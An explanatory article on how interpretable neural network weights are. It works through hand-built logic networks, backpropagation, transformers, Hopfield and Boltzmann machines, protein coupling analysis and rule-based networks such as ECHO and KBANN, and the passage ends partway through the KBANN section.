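# How interpretable are the learned weights of neural networks trained by backpropagation?

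## What a weight is and what it would mean to read one

An artificial neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers by passing them through many simple units. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it and sends on a result. A weight is the number on a connection between two units, and it determines how strongly and in which direction one affects the other. Programmers choose the network's layout, but a training procedure usually sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Image classifiers and language models both work this way, and the largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights.

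Anyone with a copy of a network can print all of its weights. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to a brain and struggle even to map which neurons connect to which. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) argue that the difficulty with networks lies in working out what the numbers represent. How hard that is depends on the kind of network and how it got its weights.

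### A network worked by hand

The value that a unit takes on a particular input is its activation. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, compute it in two steps that most later networks share:

xⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ yᵢ + bⱼ  and then  yⱼ = f(xⱼ)

Here yᵢ is the activation of unit i, wⱼᵢ is the weight on the connection from unit i to unit j, and bⱼ is the bias of unit j, a constant added to the total. One can treat the bias as one more weight, on an extra input that always equals 1. The function f turns the total into an activation. It may be a step function, which gives 1 for totals above zero and 0 otherwise, or a smooth S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Many modern networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

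The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes a network with two inputs and one output that computes a logical AND. We can call the inputs "has hooves" and "has mane" and the output "horse", give both connections a weight of 1, set the bias to −1.5 and let f be the step function. The total is then −1.5 with neither feature present, −0.5 with one and 0.5 with both, so "horse" turns on only for an animal with hooves and a mane.

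We can read the weight of 1 from "has hooves" to "horse" as meaning that hooves count towards horse, because the designer named both ends of the connection. The weights in the first layer of an image classifier are partly readable in the same way, because they lead from the red, green and blue values of the picture. Voss and colleagues note that people often display those weights as small images and seldom look at any others.

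Even when the units at both ends have names, a single weight supports only a modest claim. Raising the bias to −0.5 makes either feature sufficient for "horse" without changing either weight. Hooves count towards "horse" in both versions, but they are required only in the original. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, describes a positive connection from a to b as a soft constraint that b should be active if a is. He adds that a soft constraint implies nothing on its own, because the others can always override it.

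Once training is over, a network's weights stay fixed, while its activations change with every input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the contents of the computer's memory while the program runs. A programmer learns very little from a line of code such as y = x + 5 until she knows what x and y stand for. Olah argues that we likewise can't understand a weight until we understand the activations it connects.

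### Hidden units and what training rewards

Many tasks need hidden units, which are neither inputs nor outputs. For example, a hall light with a switch at each end should be on when exactly one switch is up. Two weights and a bias can't produce this behavior, but adding one hidden unit, h, can. Each switch feeds h with a weight of 1, and h has a bias of −1.5, so h turns on only when both switches are up. Each switch also feeds the light with a weight of 1, h feeds the light with a weight of −2, and the light has a bias of −0.5. The light's total is then −0.5 with both switches down, 0.5 with one up, and −0.5 with both up.

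Until we know what h represents, the −2 means only that h counts against the light. We have to work out from the weights into h that it comes on only when both switches are up. We can then read the −2 as meaning that two raised switches cancel each other. Likewise, knowing that a switch counts towards h is uninformative until we know what h represents.

Worse, h could have stood for something else. If we change its incoming weights to −1 and −1 and its bias to 1.5, h is on *unless* both switches are up. If we also change its weight to the light to +2 and the light's bias to −2.5, all four answers are the same as before, but every weight on the connections to and from h has changed sign.

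Backpropagation is the usual procedure for finding weights in networks with hidden units. It starts from small random weights, runs an example forward through the layers and compares the outputs with the desired ones. Rumelhart and colleagues measure the error as E = ½ Σ (y − d)², where y is an actual output, d is the desired one, and the sum runs over outputs and examples. The procedure then works backwards from the output layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how E would change with each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers E:

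Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

The learning rate ε sets the size of each weight change. The calculation needs a slope, so trained networks use the S-shaped curve or the ReLU instead of the step function. Hidden units do not appear in the formula for E. Both hall-light networks have zero error, and the update rule does not favour the one that a person would find easier to explain. Rumelhart and colleagues wanted readable weights in one of their networks, so they added a separate rule that shrank every weight by 0.2 percent after each change. Weights that did little to reduce the error then shrank towards zero.

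### Local and distributed representation

In the horse network, one unit stands for one thing. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this a local representation, and later writers often call it localist. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit is part of the patterns for many things.

The difference matters a great deal for weights. In one of their examples, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If chimpanzees have their own unit, a single connection from it to "likes onions" can store the fact without changing the gorilla unit's connections. If three units instead represent all the apes, chimpanzees could be the pattern (1, 1, 0) and gorillas (1, 0, 1). If the weights to "likes onions" start at zero and the output is the plain weighted sum, raising the weights from the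 two units active for chimpanzees to 0.5 each gives chimpanzees a total of 1, but it also gives gorillas 0.5 because the patterns share a unit.

Hinton and colleagues count this as a virtue, and it does help learning, because what the network learns about one ape carries over to similar apes. But it makes the weights harder to read. The 0.5 on the shared connection is both half of a fact about chimpanzees and a guess about gorillas, and each further fact about apes changes that number again. Hinton and colleagues point out that no single place in such a network holds the memory of a particular item. They are also wary of local networks. A designer who sets every connection by hand may feel that she understands the result, but that feeling can be an illusion if the network's behavior depends on the whole web of influences.

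One can name directions as well as single units. The activations of a layer can be treated as a list of numbers, or vector, and a direction is then a fixed mixture of units. In Olah's example, the vector for a word might vary along one direction between singular and plural and along another between male and female, with neither direction lined up with any one unit. Researchers call a property that a network represents in this way a feature. A network can also store more features than it has units, in which case the features overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

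### The parts of a transformer

Much recent work on reading weights concerns transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The description below draws on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

The token embedding is a table of weights with one vector for every token the model can take in. The model looks up each token's vector and places it at that token's position in the text. These vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

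Each position carries a running total called the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, and every layer adds its output to it. The stream does no computing itself, but earlier layers affect later ones through it because each layer takes its input from the total so far.

An attention layer moves information between positions using several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head calculates how much information to take from the current position and each earlier one, and adds a transformed copy of that information to the stream. The product of the query and key weight matrices controls which positions a head takes information from, and the product of the output and value matrices controls what information it moves.

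An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It is the older kind of network with hidden units, placed inside the transformer. One weight matrix maps the stream to the hidden units, and another maps the hidden units back to the stream. There are usually about four times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP block.

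The last matrix, the unembedding, turns the stream into one score for each token in the output vocabulary, the list of tokens the model can produce. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. So the tokens at a transformer's input and output have names, but the things connected by the weights in between do not.

### Ablation and two measures of change

To find out what part of a network does, researchers often ablate it, meaning they remove it and compare the altered network's output with the original's. They set a weight to zero, or replace the output of a unit or larger component with zero or its average over many inputs. For a unit, the average is often fairer, since the unit may never output zero in normal use, and setting it to zero would then disturb the network beyond the effect of the missing information.

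Ablation can understate what a part of a network does. If the horse network has two weights of 1.5 and a bias of −1, an animal with hooves and a mane produces a total of 2. Deleting either weight lowers the total to 0.5, which is still enough to turn on the "horse" output, so an experimenter who deletes only one weight at a time might conclude that neither matters. Deleting both lowers the total to −1 and turns the output off.

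For language models, the comparison needs a measure suited to probabilities, and two are common. The first, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a text. Lower scores are better. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and one that gives it 0.25 scores 1.39. Training usually means lowering cross-entropy, which takes the place of E above.

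Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two sets of probabilities, regardless of which token was right. If the original model gives token t the probability P(t) and the altered model gives it Q(t), the divergence is Σ P(t) log (P(t)/Q(t)), which is zero only when both models give every token the same probability.

An altered network can predict the right token as well as the original while behaving differently. Suppose the original model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong ones 0.4 and 0.1, and an ablation swaps the probabilities of the two wrong ones. Cross-entropy stays at 0.69, but the KL divergence from the original model's output is 0.42.

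### Four tests of a stable meaning

A plausible label for a weight is easy to come by and may be worth little. A weight, or a larger piece of the parameters, has a stable meaning to the extent that it passes four tests:

1. A short description fits it.
2. The description holds on new inputs, which played no part in writing it.
3. The same piece turns up when someone retrains the network from another random start, though perhaps on a different hidden unit.
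4. The description predicts what happens to the output when someone changes the piece.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) apply similar checks to the units of an image classifier. They test units on synthetic images, look for counterparts in other models, and set weights by hand from their description of a unit to see whether this reproduces its behaviour.

A weight can pass some of the tests and fail another. Suppose the horse network's bias is held at −1 and the network is trained on horses, which all have hooves and a mane, and on other animals that have neither. The weight from hooves starts at 1 and the weight from mane at −1. The total for the first horse is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the output is off when it should be on. The delta rule, a forerunner of backpropagation for networks without hidden units, changes each weight by the learning rate times the error times the input.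 With a learning rate of 1, it adds 1 to both weights, which become 2 and 0. Every answer is now correct, so learning stops. If the weights had started at −1 and 1, they would have ended at 0 and 2.

We can describe the hooves weight of 2 as "hooves alone turn on horse". This description is short enough, and it also holds on a new animal. Given a pig, which has hooves and no mane, the network outputs "horse", which is wrong but is what the description predicts. Setting the weight to zero turns "horse" off for every horse in the training set, also as predicted. But the description is false for the network that began at −1 and 1, where the same connection has a weight of 0. The weight fails on retraining because its value depended on the random starting values.

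Reading the two weights together works better. They add up to 2 in both networks, so the reading "hooves and mane together turn on horse" still holds after retraining. But it gives no prediction for the pig, on which the two networks disagree.

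## Attractor networks: weights as correlations between features

The horse network's weights depended on their starting values. Computing the weights directly from the examples removes that dependence. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) described the best-known network of this kind. Its weights are unusually easy to read because each one measures how often two features go together, and those features can have names.

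### Storing patterns

A Hopfield network is an attractor network, meaning that its units feed back on one another until their activity settles into one of several stable patterns. Every unit connects to every other unit but not to itself, and the weight from i to j equals the weight from j to i. Hopfield used activations of 0 or 1, but the arithmetic is simpler if each unit's activation xᵢ is −1 or +1. The units update one at a time in random order. Each unit's activation becomes the sign of its total weighted input, Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ, or stays the same if that total is zero.

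To show that this process comes to rest, Hopfield gave each state of the network an energy, by analogy with magnetic materials:

E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

A positive weight between two units lowers the energy E when they agree, and a negative weight lowers it when they differ. When unit i flips, E changes by −Δxᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ, where Δxᵢ is the change in its activation. A unit flips only to match the sign of this sum, so Δxᵢ and the sum have the same sign and E decreases. A network of N units has only 2ᴺ states, so E can't keep decreasing, and eventually no unit flips.

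Storing a pattern means choosing weights that make it one of these resting states. For any two units in the pattern, the product xᵢxⱼ is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. Suppose we set each weight to this product divided by N. When the network is in the pattern, the total reaching unit i is xᵢ(N − 1)/N, which has the sign that unit i already has, so nothing flips. For several patterns, we add up their contributions:

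wᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ xᵢ xⱼ

The sum runs over the stored patterns. Each weight is therefore the number of patterns in which two features agree minus the number in which they differ, all divided by the number of units. Hopfield left out the 1/N, which shrinks all the weights equally and doesn't affect the updates.

### Two birds in four units

Take four units that stand for "has feathers", "flies", "swims" and "has fur", in that order. A robin is (+,+,−,−) and a penguin is (+,−,+,−). Storing both gives these weights:

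| Pair of features | Product for robin | Product for penguin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| feathers, flies | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| feathers, swims | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| feathers, fur | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| flies, swims | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| flies, fur | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| swims, fur | +1 | −1 | 0 |

So w₁₄ and w₂₃ are −0.5 and the other weights are 0. With these weights, the robin is stable. The feathers unit receives −0.5 × −1 = 0.5 and stays on, the fur unit receives −0.5 and stays off, and the flying and swimming units keep their values in the same way. The penguin is stable for the same reasons. The network can also complete a partial description. If we hold "feathers" and "swims" at +1 and let the other two units update, both turn off, which gives the penguin.

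Correcting an error is less reliable. Suppose we start with a robin that also has fur, (+,+,−,+). If the fur unit updates first, it turns off and we get the robin back. But if the feathers unit updates first, it turns off instead, and the network settles on a pattern we never stored, a furry animal that flies and doesn't swim, like a bat. This pattern is the penguin with every sign reversed. Reversing every sign leaves all the products unchanged, so whenever a pattern is stable, its opposite is too.

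We can read the −0.5 between feathers and fur as "feathers and fur exclude each other". Computing the weights again gives the same number because the formula doesn't start from random values. We can also use this reading to predict what happens if we set that weight to zero and hold only "feathers" on. The fur unit receives no input and stays in its initial state, while flying and swimming still exclude each other.

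But the robin is spread across all six weights. It contributes +0.25 or −0.25 to each, so erasing it would mean subtracting all six contributions, and the four weights that are now zero would become +0.25 or −0.25. We also can't tell from the weights which animals we stored, because a bat and an otter (the robin reversed) would have produced the same numbers.

We can't tell from a weight of 0 alone whether opposite pieces of evidence cancelled out or there was no evidence. The weight between feathers and flying is 0 because the two features agree in the robin and differ in the penguin, but it would also be 0 if we had stored nothing.

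### Crosstalk and the capacity limit

In larger networks, stored patterns interfere with one another. When the network is in one of its P stored patterns, that pattern contributes a signal close to xᵢ to the total reaching unit i, which keeps the unit at its stored value. The other patterns add crosstalk, which for random patterns averages zero and has a typical size of about √(P/N). In a network of 100 units, that is about 0.2 with 5 patterns and 0.4 with 15, compared with a signal of size 1. A unit flips to the wrong value when the crosstalk opposes the signal and exceeds it. Each wrong unit then disturbs the totals of all the others, so errors can spread.

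Hopfield simulated networks of 100 units. With 5 random patterns, almost all were stable and could be recalled exactly. With 15, about half drifted to states with fewer than five errors, and the rest drifted to quite different states. He estimated that a network of N units can store about 0.15N patterns. Later calculations for random patterns give a limit of about 0.138N, beyond which stored patterns merge into stable states that resemble none of them.

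Each weight remains an accurate count even when the network is overloaded. Hopfield stored 500 patterns in 100 units and found that none of them was stable, yet every weight still equalled the number of patterns in which its two units agreed minus the number in which they disagreed. We could therefore read every weight correctly and still be wrong about what the network would recall.

The exact size of a weight may also matter little, though discarding it reduces capacity somewhat. In another simulation, Hopfield replaced every weight with its sign. Nine patterns stored this way in 100 units produced about as many errors as twelve stored with the full weights.

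### From correlations to direct couplings

A correlation between two features does not show that they affect each other directly. Suppose rain makes cars skid only by wetting the road. Rain and skidding will still often occur together, so Hopfield's formula will put a positive weight between them.

A Boltzmann machine handles this case better. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, kept Hopfield's symmetric weights and energy but made the updates random, so that a unit usually moves towards lower energy and occasionally moves the other way. Left to run, the network visits each state x with probability

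P(x) = e^(−E(x)) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^(−E) over all states and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The energy now also includes a bias for each unit. Training adjusts the weights until the network, running freely, produces the same correlations as the data:

Δwᵢⱼ = ε (⟨xᵢxⱼ⟩ in the data − ⟨xᵢxⱼ⟩ in the network)

The angle brackets denote averages. For example, suppose the true weights are 1 between rain and wet roads, 1 between wet roads and skids, and 0 between rain and skids, with no biases. The average product is 0.76 for each directly connected pair and 0.58 for rain and skids. Hopfield's formula would give rain and skids a weight about three-quarters as large as the others. Boltzmann training, given enough data, gives them a weight of 0, because the other two weights already account for the correlation.

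These fitted weights don't depend on where training starts. Training climbs the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the data. Per example, this is

L = Σ wᵢⱼ ⟨xᵢxⱼ⟩ + Σ bᵢ ⟨xᵢ⟩ − log Z

where the averages come from the data and the first sum counts each pair once. The first two terms rise or fall in a straight line as the weights change. Log Z curves upwards, because its second derivative in any direction is a variance, which can't be negative. Subtracting it leaves a surface that is concave, meaning that it curves only downwards and has no separate peaks. Hinton (2007), in *Boltzmann Machines*, gives the consequence: if the data specify the state of every unit, there is no optimum except the best one. With finite weights the variance is in fact always above zero, so there can be only one best set of weights.

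If two features agree in every example, increasing the weight between them always improves the fit, so the best weight is infinite. Ackley and colleagues dealt with a version of this problem by randomly flipping a few bits of their training examples, so that no combination was impossible.

The weights are also unique only for a given set of measured features. If we leave out whether the road is wet and fit the weights to rain and skids alone, the weight between them rises from 0 to 0.66. Neuroscientists face this problem when they fit such a model to recordings of neurons. *Inverse statistical problems* (2017), a review of methods for inferring couplings from data, warns that the fitted couplings do not describe physical connections between the neurons. A strong coupling between two neurons may come from a third neuron that nobody recorded.

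### What hidden units change

Pairwise weights can't capture every regularity. Suppose three units represent a hall light and the two switches that control it. Only four of their eight combined states can occur, and any two units agree in two of those four and differ in the other two. If the four states are equally likely, every correlation is zero, so the best pairwise model has all its weights and biases at zero and gives the four impossible states the same probability as the four real ones. Ackley and colleagues use a rule of this kind, that an even number of three units must be on, to show why a Boltzmann machine sometimes needs hidden units.

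With hidden units, a unique answer is no longer guaranteed. For each example, the log-likelihood now includes the logarithm of a sum over all the states the hidden units could take. That term curves upwards, so the log-likelihood as a whole can have several peaks. The symmetry between hidden units also shows this. Two hidden units can swap all their connections without changing the probabilities of the visible patterns. If the log-likelihood were concave, weights halfway between the two versions would have to fit at least as well. But those weights make the two hidden units identical, so a network that needs two different hidden units fits worse.

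Experiments by Ackley and colleagues show how much freedom this leaves. In one network, two groups of four visible units were connected to each other only through two hidden units. In each example, one unit in the first group was on together with its partner in the second. Two hidden units have four on-off combinations, so a solution has to give each pair its own combination, and there are 24 ways to do that. All 250 runs found a solution. The task favored no particular solution, so knowing what a hidden unit did in one run would not tell us what it did in the next. With eight pairs and three hidden units, 16 of 20 runs gave every pair its own combination, and the other four found only seven combinations.

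A network can sometimes be described without its hidden units. In a restricted Boltzmann machine, connections run only between visible and hidden units. *Higher-order interactions in statistical physics and machine learning* (2020) derives equivalent couplings among only the visible units, including couplings of three or more units. These couplings link only named features, and exchanging hidden units does not affect them. But 20 visible units form more than a million possible groups, so listing every coupling is practical only for small machines or when most couplings are negligible.

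### Checking fitted weights against proteins

We can learn something about the world from fitted couplings, and protein research offers an unusually good test of this. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a compact shape, bringing distant parts of the chain into contact. Related species have slightly different versions of the same protein. If two positions touch, a harmful change at one may survive only when a change at the other compensates for it, so the two positions vary together across species. But if position i touches j and j touches k, then i and k will also vary together even if they don't touch, which is the same problem as in the rain-and-skids example.

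*Direct-coupling analysis of residue co-evolution captures native contacts across many protein families* (Morcos, Pagnani and colleagues, 2011) fitted a pairwise model to separate the direct relations from the indirect ones. Each position in the chain acts as a unit with 21 possible values instead of two, one for each of the 20 amino acids and one for a gap. The weight between two positions is therefore a table with an entry for each pair of values.

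The larger tables bring back some ambiguity, because adding a constant to a row of a table and subtracting it from the corresponding bias doesn't change any probability. Morcos and colleagues fixed the entries by a convention, measuring them all relative to one of the 21 values. They then reduced each table to a single score, called direct information, which measures how strongly two positions would be related if the coupling between them were the only one. The score doesn't depend on the convention, because they refit the biases when computing it.

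They also could not maximise the likelihood exactly, because Z has 21ᴸ terms for a chain of length L, too many to add up. Instead, they tabulated how far each pair of values departed from independence and inverted the resulting matrix, which was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than an earlier method. Applied to rain, wet roads and skids, matrix inversion correctly gives a weight of 0 between rain and skids, but it puts the other two weights at 1.8 instead of 1. It can find the right connections and still get their strengths wrong, which matters less when the aim is to rank pairs.

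Morcos and colleagues tested 131 protein families, most of them bacterial, each with more than 1,000 sufficiently different sequences and at least two good crystal structures. The families had 856 structures in all, which the researchers did not use in the fitting. They counted two positions as touching if any of their atoms were within 8 ångströms (0.8 billionths of a metre), and ignored pairs fewer than five positions apart along the chain because these are close anyway.

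On average, 84 percent of the 20 highest-scoring pairs were real contacts. That figure uses the structure that best matched the predictions in each family, which favors the method, but the results were similar across all the structures. Ranking pairs by mutual information, a measure of correlation that doesn't separate direct from indirect relations, was less accurate. In one bacterial protein, 19 of the top 20 pairs by direct information were contacts, compared with 13 by mutual information. The gap grew further down the lists. Morcos and colleagues counted how many pairs they could accept in each structure while keeping 70 percent of them correct. The median was 52 pairs for direct information and 5 for mutual information.

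Some of the apparent mistakes had a physical explanation. In one protein, 3 of the top 20 pairs were far apart within a single molecule, but seven copies of the molecule form a ring, and the three pairs touch where neighboring copies meet. In another, two positions more than 14 ångströms apart were strongly coupled because both bind the same metal ion. The model had no unit for the ion, so the ion's effect appeared as a coupling between the two positions. The researchers looked for these explanations after seeing the mismatches, so the explanations are weaker evidence than the 84 percent.

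Developers still release software for direct coupling analysis, such as *adabmDCA 2.0* (2025). For predicting protein structure, though, *Inverse statistical problems* already noted the success of neural networks trained on both sequences and known structures. The pairwise model's advantage is that each coupling has a definite meaning that researchers can check against a crystal structure.

### Whole patterns in rows of weights

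In Hopfield's network, all the stored patterns share one table of weights. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, changed the energy so that each pattern keeps its own row of numbers. For each stored memory, the network computes an overlap, the sum of the products of the memory's entries and the current activations. The energy is

E = −Σ F(overlap)

where the sum runs over memories and F raises the overlap to a power n. With n = 2, squaring the overlap produces only products of pairs, and the memories collapse into Hopfield's table. With n = 3 it produces products of three units, and no table of pairwise weights can hold them.

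Higher powers also reduce crosstalk. A memory with an overlap 90 percent as large as the best match's contributes 81 percent as much to the energy when n = 2, but only 4 percent when n = 30. Krotov and Hopfield calculate that a network of 100 units can store about 11 random patterns without error when n = 2, about 360 when n = 3 and about 7,240 when n = 4.

They then used backpropagation to learn the memories. The task was to classify images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network had 784 units for the pixels, 10 for the possible answers, and 2,000 memories that started as random numbers. It classified each image with a single update of the answer units. They show that this network is equivalent to an ordinary one with a single hidden layer. Each memory corresponds to a hidden unit, whose incoming weights are the pixel part of the memory and whose outgoing weights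 are the answer part. The case n = 2 corresponds to ReLU hidden units.

Each incoming weight belongs to a pixel, so each memory can be displayed as an image. Krotov and Hopfield show 25 memories from each of four networks, chosen at random, which is a fairer sample than the clearest ones would be. With n = 2 or 3, the memories looked like fragments that could help to recognise several digits, and none looked like a digit itself. Krotov and Hopfield call these fragments features, using the word in a narrower sense than usual. With n = 20, many memories were recognisable digits. With n = 30, most were prototypes, which are blurred versions of a whole digit or a large part of one.

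The outgoing weights also changed. At low n, most memories supported three to five different answers, while at n = 30 more than 40 percent supported only one. Krotov and Hopfield also compared how much each memory contributed to the answer for each test image. At n = 30, for more than 8,000 of the 10,000 images, no other memory came within 10 percent of the largest contribution. At low n, several memories usually contributed about equally, so reading one row would explain only part of an answer.

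The readable networks remained competitive in accuracy even at n of about 20, so backpropagation can produce recognizable rows of weights if the designer picks a suitable activation function. It is less clear that the rows have a stable meaning, because Krotov and Hopfield don't report whether the same prototypes return on retraining, or whether deleting one has the effect that its appearance suggests. Handwritten digits are also a favorable case, since an average of many sevens still looks like a seven.

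*Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) found that prototypes can also form without high powers, in the traditional network where n = 2. Hopfield's formula can produce them when the examples resemble one another, because their shared features add up in the weights while their differences tend to cancel. But such a prototype is a stable state of the whole network with no row of weights of its own, and one has to run the network to find it.

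*Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability* (2025) describes a dense associative memory trained to classify the states of other Hopfield networks, and calls its weights only "mildly interpretable". The incoming weights came to resemble the energy profiles of the states, and the outgoing weights measured how much each memory influenced each class.

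Work from 2026 mostly concerns when prototypes form and what they are useful for. In *Hierarchical Prototype Emergence in Modern Hopfield Models*, Cowsik and Sriram (2026) use an exactly solvable model, in which the stored memories belong to families, to study whether the network can recover the general pattern behind each family. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) cites Krotov and Hopfield's finding that networks with prototypes are much harder to fool with deliberately altered images than networks with features. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) warns against extending that result to other networks just because their activation functions use high powers.

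Designers of larger image models have also borrowed the idea of separate memories. *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) argues that a bank of explicit memory slots lets us interpret which slots are active for a given image. That claim is about activations, and knowing which slots are active helps only if we know what each slot contains. The digit memories were easy to inspect because their weights connected directly to pixels, but the weights of a slot deeper in a network don't.

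## Symbolic connectionist networks before and after training

A modeller can give weights a meaning even without pixel inputs, by deciding what every unit stands for before choosing any weights. In a symbolic connectionist network, units stand for named concepts or propositions, and links stand for stated relations between them. The weights are easy to read at the start, so such a network is a good test of whether readable weights stay readable after backpropagation.

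### Reading words with named units

McClelland and Rumelhart (1981) built a well-known network of this kind in *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception* to model how people read four-letter words. One layer of units stands for the strokes that make up letters, the next for letters and the last for whole words, with separate stroke and letter units for each position. The unit for W in first position has a positive link to the unit for WORK and a negative link to the unit for FORK. Word units inhibit one another, and each sends activation back to the units for its letters.

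McClelland and Rumelhart chose one strength for each kind of link, so every link from a letter to a word that contains it has the same weight. We can read that weight as "this letter is evidence for this word".

Suppose a smudge covers part of the last letter of WORK, and the remaining strokes fit K and R equally well. The first three letters activate the unit for WORK, which sends activation back to K. There is no unit for WORR to do the same for R, so K ends up more active than R. People similarly identify a letter more accurately within a word than on its own. The links also let us predict that removing the one from WORK back to K should eliminate most of K's advantage.

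### Two explanations of a wet lawn

Thagard (1989), in *Explanatory coherence*, applied the same approach to whole propositions. His program, ECHO, is designed to identify which of several competing hypotheses best explains the evidence, and he ran it on more than a dozen complex cases from science and law. The user enters which propositions explain or contradict which others. ECHO then creates a unit for each proposition, with positive two-way links between hypotheses and what they explain, and negative two-way links between propositions that contradict each other. If two hypotheses explain something only jointly, ECHO lowers the weights of their links, which favors simpler explanations.

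A special unit always has an activation of 1 and a positive link to each piece of evidence, so observations have some credibility of their own. Every other activation lies between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). At each step, all the units update together:

netⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ

new aⱼ = (1 − d) aⱼ + netⱼ (1 − aⱼ)  if netⱼ is positive

new aⱼ = (1 − d) aⱼ + netⱼ (1 + aⱼ)  otherwise

Here aⱼ is the activation of unit j, and the decay d pulls it back towards zero. The factors (1 − aⱼ) and (1 + aⱼ) shrink as the activation nears either limit.

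Suppose the lawn and the road are both wet in the morning. The hypothesis that it rained overnight explains both observations. The hypothesis that the night was dry and a sprinkler ran explains only the wet lawn. Each "explains" link has a weight of 0.04, the "contradicts" link has a weight of −0.06, and the links from the special unit each have a weight of 0.05. The decay is 0.05, and the four units start at 0.01.

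On the first update, the lawn unit's net input is 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0508, and its activation becomes 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.0508 × 0.99 = 0.06. The road unit also rises to about 0.06. The two hypotheses hardly move, because the evidence was still almost inactive when they updated. On the second update, rain receives support from both observations and a net input of 0.0042, while the sprinkler receives only 0.0018. Further updates give these values:

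| Updates | Lawn is wet | Road is wet | Rain | Sprinkler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 40 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Settled | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.52 | −0.15 |

The sprinkler hypothesis gains activation at first because the wet lawn supports it. Once rain is active enough, the negative link between the two outweighs that support, and after about 45 updates the sprinkler's activation falls below zero. From then on its input to rain is positive, since a negative activation times a negative weight is positive.

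### Do the names mean anything?

Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, warned researchers about "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names a procedure UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands something. McDermott suggested giving the procedure a meaningless name such as G0034 and seeing whether anyone still found it impressive.

ECHO is open to the same objection. If we rename its four units G1 to G4, they settle at exactly the same values, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on what the units represent. The program also never checks whether a hypothesis explains the evidence. If we specify that the sprinkler explains the wet road, it adds the link. So the weights are readable because the modeller labelled them, and we learn nothing from reading them that the modeller didn't already know.

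The modeller doesn't know in advance how the network will settle, so the links make predictions that can be wrong. If we delete the link between rain and the wet road, the two hypotheses have equal support and should settle at the same value. Both settle at 0.19. Researchers can also compare the settled values with people's judgements. Schank and Ranney examined whether ECHO predicts how people evaluate explanations, and Read and Marcus-Newhall (1993) used it to closely reproduce people's ratings of explanations. These results support the pattern of links but provide little evidence about the units' names, because any other four propositions with the same relations would produce the same numbers.

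The size of the weights is a further difficulty. Mills and Gutierrez (2016), in *Paul Thagard Explanatory Coherence*, object that the programmer sets ECHO's parameters and that their values seem arbitrary. These values can change the outcome. If we weaken the contradiction in our example from −0.06 to −0.02, the sprinkler hypothesis settles at 0.23 instead of −0.15, so ECHO accepts it instead of rejecting it. Thagard's defence was that the same default values worked across many different cases.

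### Turning rules into weights

Backpropagation could set the weights, but it might also change what the units stand for. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik tested this in the early 1990s with KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks). They turned written rules into a network, trained it, and then tried to recover the rules from it.

*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) explains how the rules become weights. For example, a rule might be that an animal is a horse if it has hooves and a mane but no stripes. KBANN gives each required condition a weight of ω and each forbidden one a weight of −ω. It gives the unit a threshold of (P − ½)ω, where P is the number of required conditions. The unit subtracts this threshold, which is a bias with its sign reversed, from its total input. Towell and Shavlik found that ω = 4 worked well, which makes the threshold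 in this example 6.

A horse without stripes produces 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, which the S-shaped curve turns into an activation of 0.88. A zebra produces 4 + 4 − 4 − 6 = −2, which gives 0.12. An animal that lacks hooves or a mane gets 0.12 or less. When any one of several conditions is enough, KBANN sets the threshold to ω/2 instead.

When a conclusion has two rules with several conditions each, KBANN gives each rule its own hidden unit. Otherwise, some conditions from one rule could combine with some from the other and wrongly activate the conclusion. These hidden units have names from the start because each stands for a known rule.

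The rules may be wrong or incomplete, so KBANN also adds inputs that don't appear in the rules and zero-weight links between neighboring layers. Finally, it makes small random changes to all the weights. Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules. Backpropagation can then strengthen the new links or weaken the old ones.

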